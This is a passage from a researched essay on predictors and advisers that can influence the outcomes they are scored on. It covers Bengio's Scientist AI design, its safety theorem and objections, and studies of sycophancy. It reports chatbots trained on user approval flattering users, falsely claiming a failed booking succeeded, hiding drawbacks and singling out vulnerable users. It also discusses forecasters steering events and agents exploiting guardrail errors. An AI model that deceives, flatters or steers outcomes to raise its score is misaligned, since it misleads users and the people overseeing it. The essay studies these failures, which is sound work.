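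Han and colleagues describe storing the forecasts, not publishing them, so the forecasts have no readers to influence. Publishing them each evening would let them affect the outcomes used to score them. Training would still be largely protected against rewarding that influence, because the system uses GRPO to compare four forecasts per question, and all four face the same outcome. Han and colleagues also compared their daily versions of each model on one shared set of 500 questions. If they instead gave each version its own audience and kept the one with the best record, they would be selecting for influence, as the crowdfunding engineers did.

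The agents in FutureWorld may also read prediction markets. If traders reacted to the model's published forecasts, the next day's prices could reflect those forecasts, and the model could treat the prices as independent evidence.

Training could also come to reward effects over a longer period. Ye and colleagues have their model forecast the same event on several dates, and in one version it carries notes from each date to the next. Training rewards each date separately, so it doesn't reward the model for writing notes that help later forecasts, and this version did slightly worse than the one without notes. The researchers leave assigning credit across dates to future work. With past events, such credit could only encourage better notes and research, but with live forecasts that people read, it would also reward an early forecast for making the event easier to predict later.

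## Training that never sees the effects of its own answers

The most developed attempt to remove a predictor's incentive to steer events is *Scientist AI*, a design led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first set out the design, and LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal, is trying to build it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as high intelligence with few ways to act and no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, June 2026, revised July 2026) presents the formal case.

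The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability, *Q*(*y* | *x*). Ordinary code around it, called the *scaffold*, controls which answers are released. Bengio and colleagues place requirements on the Predictor's data, its training target and the signals that training may use.

### Facts and records of what people said

Before training, a program would rewrite every item of data as one of two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program, or a proven theorem. A *communication act* records that a particular source said something at a given place and date. Most text becomes a communication act. For example, a page by the Flat Earth Society becomes a true record that the society made a claim in 2025, without settling whether the claim is true. Even "Hello!", which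 is neither true nor false, can become a true statement that somebody said "Hello!"

The Predictor then learns to explain these records. Whenever a source asserts a claim, a second component, the *Explainer*, has to include "the claim is true" as a possible explanation, and the Predictor has to give that explanation a probability. The Explainer can add other explanations, such as the source's motives.

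Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and its maker would announce success with probability 0.95 if it works and 0.80 if it doesn't. The chance of an announcement is then 0.475 + 0.4 = 0.875. If the company does announce success, the chance that the drug works is 0.475 ÷ 0.875, or about 0.54. A model trained to imitate press releases learns the 0.875 chance of an announcement, but a patient needs to know the 0.54 chance that the drug works.

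Most of the verified facts would come from mathematics, software and science, while many users will ask about people and politics. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the verified facts serve mainly to teach the Predictor a wording for stating what is true, which users can then apply to other subjects. This assumes that what the Predictor learns from the verified facts carries over to those subjects. Bengio and colleagues support the assumption by arguing that one fact about the world can explain what many different people say, so a model that includes such facts describes the data more briefly. Their argument is convincing for the shape of the Earth, but less so where nearly everyone in the data shares a mistake, because the simplest explanation may then be that they are right. Bengio also said in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) that he could not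 completely rule out that the meaning of these statements would drift during training.

### A single target

Training aims at a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on the data. The prior, *P*₀, covers causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. If *D*ₙ is a dataset of *n* records, the target is

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

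The training loss must be zero if *Q* matches *P*ₙ on every question and positive otherwise.

On the crowdfunding site, a forecaster scored on live results lowered its loss by making campaigns more predictable. The Predictor can't gain from influence in this way, because its loss measures how far its answer is from the probability that the existing records support. *P*ₙ stays the same for that training run, whatever happens after the site publishes a forecast.

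Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers follow from the prior and the data, and don't depend on the effects those answers will have. An honest answer can still be wrong. Nobody can compute *P*ₙ exactly for a model of the whole world, and the results on accuracy assume that the Predictor gets close to it given enough computing power. Their paper gives conditions that the loss function must meet but doesn't provide a finished one, and it leaves the program that rewrites the data to future work.

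### No feedback from deployment

In *consequence-invariant training*, the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on live outcomes. It also rules out keeping the forecaster with the better live record, as the crowdfunding engineers did. They would have to compare their forecasters on the fixed dataset instead.

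The ban covers the predicted consequences of an answer as well as the real ones. Otherwise a training program could simulate readers' reactions and reward answers that made later questions easier in the simulation. Training may still penalise the Predictor for misjudging the effects of a published forecast. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.

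Bengio and colleagues also define invariance formally. Training is invariant if it treats a predictor and its reshuffled version alike, for any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, within limits of ¼ and ¾. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a forecaster could steer the marker to position 5 by publishing ¾ whenever it was to the left of 5 and ¼ whenever it was to the right.

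Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant predictor that gives 0.75 at position 3 must give 0.25 at position −3. Giving 0.25 there moves the marker away from 5, so the predictor can't steer towards 5 from both positions. It could still steer the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

How much this protects people depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which the paper doesn't analyse. The paper requires only the training process to be invariant, because an imperfect predictor will almost certainly make some lopsided errors. It leaves the exact relationship between the formal definition and the plain-language ban to future work. The plain-language version seems more useful for now, since an auditor could check much of it by reading the training code.

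### Questions whose answers change the outcome

When readers may react to a forecast, the Predictor receives the published answer as part of the question. It estimates *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*)), where "do" again means that somebody sets the value. A forecast set by do(answer = 0.9) affects only what happens next. It isn't evidence that the campaign is good, whereas learning that a site had published a forecast of 0.9 normally would be.

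For the earlier campaign, the correct estimate is 0.75 if the site publishes 0.9. Each question has one correct answer, and the Predictor doesn't choose which forecast the site will publish. The scaffold makes that choice, by looking for a value that satisfies

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*)).

This is the fixed-point condition. The scaffold finds one value that meets it for the campaign, 0.6, and three for the bank: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. It must then choose among the bank's three values by explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, choosing the value with the lowest predicted harm would select 0.1.

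If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the condition, but this can leave people worse off than another forecast would. For the regulator who steps in when a bank's published risk reaches 50%, a forecast of 49% is 31 points too low and a forecast of 50% is 40 points too high. A scaffold that minimises the error therefore publishes 49%, so the regulator stays out and the bank remains in danger. The design also permits a safety criterion, under which the scaffold would publish 50%.

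The scaffold's choice still greatly influences events, but it is written in code that people can read and argue about. This transparency seems to be the design's best feature. Training with an ordinary proper score would hide the choice among forecasts in the learned parameters, and would usually reward a false forecast.

The method depends on good estimates of how readers react. If the Predictor estimated the campaign's chance as 0.3 + 0.4*q* when it was really 0.3 + 0.5*q*, the scaffold would publish 0.5 and the true chance would be 0.55. Before the system is first deployed, there are no records of how people react to it. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues, who credit earlier work on oracles for the approach, say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions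 is an open problem.

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a *guardrail*, to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the scaffold releases an answer and if it withholds one. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction. The formal rule compares the *log-odds* of harm, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), in the two cases. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7.

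### The safety theorem

Training could still arrive at a harmful predictor by accident, and the paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. It begins with a harmful event *H* chosen by the designers, such as the system escaping human control. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. At every step of training,

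probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors' definitions group randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands by their loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

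Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across bands cannot be higher. This proves the inequality for any C_bad and R_shell that fit the definitions. Bengio and colleagues also argue, but do not prove, that both numbers are small.

Their argument about R_shell concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 users, it might have to pass 100 unsafe messages to each, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000 of predictors would make them all. They use this only as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem.

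If the errors were not independent, R_shell could be far larger. A predictor that underestimated slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors for that same reason. If one predictor in a million had this flaw and was dangerous because of it, R_shell would be at least one in a million, however many messages the harm required.

An appendix gives a geometric version, which treats a predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction. Suppose there are a million independent directions, one for each question, and 10,000 of them are relevant to the harm. On average, 1% of the squared error falls on these harmful directions. By the appendix's formula, the chance that at least 5% does is below 10^−8,900. With only 100 independent directions, one of them harmful, the formula's upper bound on that chance is 0.13. Neural networks generalise because their answers to related questions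 change together, so there may be far fewer independent directions than questions. The appendix includes the caveat that large harmful errors could stop being rare if they lie along directions in which predictors of similar loss commonly differ.

The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, which is a good reason to expect no targeted search for them. But gradient descent favours some kinds of network over others with the same loss, so a kind that is very rare at the start of training may be common by the end. The argument therefore holds only if dangerousness is unrelated to whatever training favours. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether gradients and other quantities available to the training program can identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors. They accept that neither factor can be computed in practice, and that a search for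 dangerous predictors could refute a claimed value but not confirm it.

They also exclude several problems from the result:

- People may misuse an honest predictor.
- The Predictor may make uncoordinated mistakes because it lacks data or computing.
- Somebody may have engineered the prior or the dataset to steer events.
- Users may attack the system with adversarial questions.
- Several predictors may interact.
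- Developers may build agents on top of the Predictor.

The theorem has another exclusion, because it measures danger by the probabilities in *P*ₙ, not by what would actually happen. A predictor that gives harmful advice does not count as dangerous if nothing in the records suggests that the advice is harmful.

The safety case also assumes that *P*ₙ itself would stay within the limit if the scaffold used it behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time does not ensure this. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the total rise of 10 would increase a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%.

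### Objections to the design

Ignoring its own influence made the counterfactual oracle less accurate. Scientist AI can in principle avoid this loss, because its scaffold accounts for the influence and publishes the fixed point.

It is less clear whether the design can match ordinary models overall. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said he expected Scientist AI to be more capable than a comparable model, because a system that learns causes should perform better when circumstances change. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this because, if it were true, companies would be putting more money into the approach. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods.

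The theory supports the narrower claim that approaching *P*ₙ improves both accuracy and safety, but it doesn't show how much computing this takes. Bengio and colleagues argue that the rewritten data keep everything needed to predict the next word, but they have not tested whether current training methods would preserve that ability. The Predictor might also be honest but not very useful. Bengio told Wiblin that if its skill in science did not carry over to human affairs, it would give probabilities far from 0 and 1.

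*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that a system cannot learn causes without acting. If two things tend to occur together, either may cause the other, something else may cause both, or the way people collected the data may have produced the pattern. More data of the same kind will not show which explanation is right. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The poster answered that a system relying on human descriptions would be an index of existing knowledge rather than a scientist.

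The objection seems too strong, because a predictor can learn from the results of randomised trials that other people ran. Bengio makes a similar point about records of other agents' actions. The Predictor would not run new experiments, but the scaffold could identify the experiment that would reduce uncertainty most and then check it for harm. This might well be slower than letting a system explore freely, which would be a disadvantage in a competitive field.

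A third concern is that a goal-directed process could develop inside the network even though training never rewards it. The training does at least include direct questions about the effects of published answers, so it leaves less undetermined than the purely historical data that Hudson and Treutlein considered. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimiser would have to either reveal its goals in the explanations, where people could find them, or make many coordinated errors about safety, which would raise the loss.

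However, the rise in loss could be very small. If safety questions get 1% of the training weight and the errors affect one in 100,000 of them, the errors account for one ten-millionth of the total weight. The reply therefore relies mainly on the claim that such predictors are rare among those with similar loss. The paper concedes that a network might also hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations.

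Bengio argues this is tolerable for a guardrail, because the guardrail can refuse whenever the Predictor is uncertain. With enough data and computing, the Predictor might leave out something it could work out, but it would not give a false statement high probability. However, this assurance holds only in the limit, so a partly trained predictor could still give high probability to a false claim about safety.

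The risk may also return when developers use the Predictor to guide an agent. They could ask it how likely each of many plans is to achieve a goal, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. Suppose a program searches a million plans, 1% of them are harmful, and the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000. Ten harmful plans get through, and if one of them scores best on the goal, the program will choose it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that even without such a program, the answer to a question about curing cancer could be a plan that involves building an agent.

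Bengio recognises that a separately trained agent could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He proposes using the same network as both agent and guardrail, training it to estimate its own errors, and keeping the agent away from plans the guardrail is uncertain about. The agent belongs to a later stage of the programme, and the published theorem does not cover it.

### Training again on a larger dataset

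A predictor in long-term use needs new data. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record what happened after deployment and add the records to a larger dataset for a later training run. The predictor's earlier answers can then affect its later training but, as with supervised retraining on the crowdfunding site, this does not by itself reward the predictor for influencing what happens.

What the next predictor learns depends on whether its training records include the published forecasts. Suppose campaigns succeed half the time without a forecast and 60% of the time after the site publishes a forecast of 0.6. If the new records include the forecasts, they contain the evidence of readers' reactions that the first dataset lacked, and the next predictor can learn that publication raised the chance of success. If the records omit the forecasts, the next predictor may attribute the higher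 success rate to better campaigns.

Choosing between predictors could bring the incentive back. Suppose developers deploy two, each on its own campaigns, and later score both on the outcomes in the enlarged dataset. Like the crowdfunding engineers, they could end up keeping the one that had made its campaigns more predictable. Each system would have influenced the records used to score it, even though the data were fixed by the time of the comparison and the paper lists metrics on fixed data as an acceptable way to choose. The wording of the ban excludes this choice, since it selects a predictor for the realised consequences of its answers, but a reviewer who checked only that the data were fixed would miss the problem. Developers could avoid it by comparing candidates only on records that none of them had affected.

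The same selection can happen across training runs. Even if every run obeyed the ban, a company might keep funding whichever design had the best record in live use. The ban covers each training process but not decisions about which processes to repeat.

### A skewed or malign posterior

Everything in the design pushes the Predictor towards *P*ₙ, so the Predictor would inherit any flaw in *P*ₙ. Rewriting the data gives some protection against planted falsehoods. A thousand fake web pages would become a thousand records that somebody published a claim, and the Predictor could explain them as a campaign of deception. Rewriting wouldn't help if an attacker falsified the records marked as facts or corrupted the program that sorts the records.

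The malign prior is a harder case, because *P*₀ favours short descriptions and must give every causal model some weight, including models that contain simulators. Bengio and colleagues say that *P*ₙ can contain models of malicious agents without being malicious itself. That is true, but it doesn't remove the problem, since Matolcsi's oracle wasn't malicious either. Bengio and colleagues also say that users could discover a simulator hypothesis by asking for explanations, and that a Predictor that believed it would expect harm and so withhold more answers.

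The last reply fails if the malign hypothesis predicts safety. Suppose it has 90% of the weight and gives a 0.1% chance that releasing some answer would cause a disaster, while the ordinary hypothesis has the other 10% and gives a 50% chance. The posterior is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%, and a guardrail with a 10% risk threshold would release the answer. The Predictor would match *P*ₙ perfectly and have zero loss. The theorem doesn't protect against this, since what counts as dangerous in it depends on *P*ₙ.

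Bengio and colleagues also expect that only a small fraction of all possible models could support a complicated harmful plan. But a prior based on description length gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions, so a few models with short descriptions could outweigh a vast number with long ones.

Two features of the design help. First, users ask about the state of the world rather than what the Predictor will observe next, so the score no longer refers directly to the system's own inputs. But under the hypothesis that everything is simulated, a question about Montreal would be about the simulated Montreal. Second, the paper requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. This excludes a world whose laws change on the day of an important decision, but not a world with constant laws whose simulators wait until that day to intervene.

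In theory, therefore, the worry still applies to the posterior target. How serious it is depends on the prior, which the paper describes only in general terms, and on whether a real network would get close enough to the ideal posterior for such hypotheses to matter.

### The state of the work in late 2026

In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no results from a trained Predictor. The only experimental paper on the page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activations, and the models could detect and locate the disturbance, often perfectly. This is relevant to whether a model might recognise that it is being trained, but it doesn't test Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing for training and evaluating core components. In November, Be Giant's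 *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still being built by researchers.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans two comparisons. In the first, it would train a small model from scratch, probably with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and the rewritten data. This would be much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply, because it depends on starting from a randomly initialised network, and an existing model has already learned to imitate people.

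Bengio hopes that deception will fall as this extra training continues, without a loss of capability. In early experiments, most of the open-weight models that LawZero tried did worse on benchmarks after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. Until LawZero finds a way around this, it cannot tell from a lower score after training with the new objective whether the objective made the model less capable.

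Neither comparison directly tests whether the training prevents steering. To test this, researchers could give the Predictor questions whose outcomes depend on the published answer, as Krueger and colleagues did with much smaller models. They could then check whether the Predictor's estimates change when a false estimate would make later questions easier.

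## Which advisory systems pose a risk

Few developers train advisory systems under restrictions like those proposed for Scientist AI. For most systems, the risk depends on what is scored in training, whether the system's answers can change it, and how people use those answers. The table assesses six kinds of system on these three factors.

| System | What training scores | Can answers move it? | What this rewards | Evidence |
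|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster fitted once to past data | Match with recorded outcomes | No, the outcomes came first | Accuracy on old records | Clear from how training works, though its use can still do harm |
| Forecaster retrained on outcomes it has affected | Match with new outcomes, or a reward based on them | Yes, from one round to the next | Honest self-fulfilling forecasts; also exaggeration if developers use rewards or select on live results | Theorems, small experiments, and real cases of forecasts changing events |
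| Adviser comparing options | Accuracy on the option taken | Yes, by changing the choice | Running down good options whose results are uncertain | Theorems and simulations |
| Chatbot trained on user approval | Ratings of its answers | Yes, the answer works directly on the person rating it | Agreement, flattery and hiding bad news | Strong for flattery; simulations for deliberate-looking steering |
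| Recommender trained on engagement | Clicks, viewing time, return visits | Yes, by changing tastes and who stays | Holding attention, and changing tastes if the score covers a long period | Mostly simulations |
| Predictor inside an agent | Accuracy, or the agent's success if they train together | Yes, the agent acts on the forecast | Forecasts that lead to rewarded actions | Mostly argument |

Forecasters fitted once to past data are the least likely to learn steering, and most outcome-trained forecasting models so far have been of this kind. The best evidence of a bad incentive affecting a system's behavior comes from chatbots. A predictor inside an agent could do the most damage, because the agent may act on a forecast without anyone questioning it first, but the case for concern about these systems is mostly theoretical.

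### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A predictive model can harm people even if it has no incentive to influence outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital fits a model to old records to predict six-month survival, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours get poor forecasts and so don't receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it best.

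An invented example shows why the hospital might not notice. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. Once doctors act on these predictions and stop giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, survival in that group falls to 20%.

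Hospitals often judge such models by how well they rank patients. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the model has harmed the patients to whom it gave poor forecasts, so the two groups now differ more.

A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% survived. But if the hospital then retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict 20%, and that prediction would stay accurate for as long as doctors withheld the treatment.

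AUC can also rise because the model helped patients, as it would if the hospital had previously treated nobody and treatment helped those with good forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for the simple treatment rules they study, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing, so it was useless for their decisions. A hospital therefore can't tell from accuracy after deployment whether the model helped. These results come from mathematics and simulation and don't show how often hospitals make the mistake, but doctors do use some prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

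### Cases outside medicine

Nuño Sempere's collection, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, gathers cases from markets, elections and public health, some of which he calls speculative. A commenter added the case with the best academic support, the Black-Scholes model for pricing options (contracts to buy or sell an asset later at a set price). The commenter says option prices varied widely before the model appeared, then converged on its figures. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a 2003 study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, which found that the model "made itself true" by shaping traders' behavior. Part of the effect came from arbitrage, because anyone who accepted the model could profit when prices departed from it.

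For elections, the evidence is thinner. Sempere thinks it plausible that overconfident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 lowered turnout among her supporters and cost her the election, but this can't be tested directly. There is better evidence that the expectation of a Clinton victory influenced the FBI director, James Comey. Days before the vote, he told Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails, and a New York Times article in the collection reports that he later acknowledged his assumption that she would win was a factor.

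A pessimistic 2014 forecast projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The actual number was far lower, but it is hard to say how much of the international response would have happened without the forecast.

Two other cases involve people who stood to gain by moving a forecast. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow, by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. A political scientist who followed the case thought the people behind the poll mainly wanted to fool the press, and that making money on the bets was secondary. Kid Rock shared the poll and said he would seriously consider running, so the poll, which was probably fake,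 may have made him more likely to run.

The other case comes from Replication Markets, a project in which people forecast whether scientific findings would replicate. Results took a long time to arrive, so the organisers paid early prizes to forecasters who agreed with an estimate calculated from all the forecasts. In one round, the organisers discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys. Forecasters could move the estimate they were rewarded for matching, which is the problem the first two checks are meant to detect.

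None of these cases involved a trained system that had learned to steer events.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot trained on approval can influence its score much more easily, because the person it advises may also rate the advice. Developers usually collect human judgements of which answers are better, train a *reward model* to predict those judgements, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, the chatbot can score higher by agreeing. Researchers call this tendency to agree *sycophancy*.

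*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when training makes a chatbot more sycophantic. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly training favours higher rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim 40% of the time before this training, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction. After training, it will agree 64% of the time with *β* = 1 and 83% with *β* = 2. A chatbot that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time reaches just 7% at *β* = 2, so the same training adds far fewer false agreements when the model already corrects the user almost every time.

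To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Stronger training on these scores would therefore make the chatbot more sycophantic on a large minority of questions, even though correct answers scored higher on most.

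They also derive how large the penalty for agreeing with false claims must be to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example above, it must be at least one point, which is the advantage that agreement had. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because people often imply a view without stating it, and a chatbot can endorse a view by leaving something out.

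This problem has already occurred in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, but it did not isolate how much each change contributed. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it partly for that reason. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to launch, much as the crowdfunding engineers chose a forecaster by its live record. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

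*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models said the poster was not at fault 51% of the time.

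The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the chatbot that gave people a more flattering picture of their conflicts.

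*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Compared with people who used a neutral chatbot, those who used a sycophantic one became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

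*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports less worrying results. The researchers gave one model different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree at almost any cost. In studies with 200 and 198 people, users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one, which suggests that extra flattery soon stops improving users' ratings. The versions also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions on policy, or in the quality of emails they wrote with the chatbot's feedback. Flattery may have less effect in a conversation about plastic bans than in one about a family quarrel.

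In experiments, researchers set in advance how sycophantic a chatbot will be, so the results can't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, most often because the chatbot validated something the user already believed.

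In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the classifer had flagged a moderate or severe risk. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Approval is therefore a seriously flawed training signal, because people can mark down only the harm they notice. However, when Sharma and colleagues selected answers using one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the share of risky answers did not change much. A developer's reward model need not copy the bias in raw ratings, although this one did little to correct it.

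Flattery doesn't require a plan to change what users do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence of steering. The researchers trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did it gave better ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

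When only 2% of simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, a chatbot trained on user approval learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no problem. The researchers admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic, and the users were language models, so this is evidence that approval training can produce such behaviour, but not that it has done so in a commercial chatbot.

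### Recommenders and predictors inside agents

A recommender trained on engagement has a similar incentive, but its score can cover a much longer period. Suppose a measured article would hold a reader for ten minutes today, while an angry one would hold them for eight but lead them to spend an extra minute on the site every day for the next 30 days. The measured article scores higher if only today's reading counts, but the angry one scores higher over the month, by 38 minutes to 10. Williams and colleagues point out that developers routinely train recommenders on real users' reactions to the current version, or on simulated users, so a recommender could learn such effects. Using a simulated news site, Krueger and colleagues showed how selection among models can speed up changes in readers' interests, but they assumed that those interests would drift.

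A predictor inside an agent can mislead it even if the predictor reports its actual estimates and has learned only from old data. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that all have a 60% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The agent will choose the plan with the highest forecast, typically about 76%, which ranks first only because its error was large and favourable.

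Training the two parts together adds an incentive, because the agent's reward also adjusts the predictor and reinforces forecasts that lead to well-rewarded actions, whether or not they were true. Developers can avoid this by training the predictor on accuracy alone and blocking the agent's reward from changing it. They would still need to check its forecasts on the plans the agent picks, since average accuracy over all plans would hide the 16-point error.

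### Training on the user's own trade-offs

*Misaligned by Design*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) by Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), found that training an adviser on what its users care about can give worse results, even by the users' own standard. For example, if a doctor considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm, penalising missed cases 99 times as heavily in training can make the adviser less useful to that doctor.

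They trained networks to read chest X-rays in two ways. One used the 99-to-1 weights throughout training. The other used an ordinary proper score, and the researchers applied the weights to the finished forecasts. With two possible diagnoses, a plain probability *q* becomes

99*q* ÷ (99*q* + 1 − *q*).

They then judged both by the weighted loss. Over five runs, the network trained on the weights had an average loss of 0.805 for pneumonia, and the one with weights added afterwards had 0.749, or 7% less. Adding the weights afterwards also gave a lower average loss in the six other comparisons, which covered other chest conditions and photographs of everyday objects. The gains ranged from 1.4% to 27%. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller, and for two of the chest conditions there was none.

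Autor and colleagues explain this by arguing that the weights weaken the incentive to learn. The formula above turns a 10% chance of pneumonia into a weighted forecast of 92%, and a 50% chance into 99%. A network trained with the weights gains little by learning to tell these patients apart, because it should give a very high number for both. Ordinary training rewards the network for telling them apart, and the doctor's priorities can be applied to its forecasts afterward.

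Networks trained with the weights still beat ordinary networks with unadjusted forecasts. The experiments cover only image classification, where the forecast can't change the answer, so they are not evidence about steering. But they remove one reason for building users' preferences into a predictor's training. In a system that can influence events, those weights could change which outcome the predictor benefits from encouraging, as the extra 0.4 did on the crowdfunding site.

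### Withholding some forecasts

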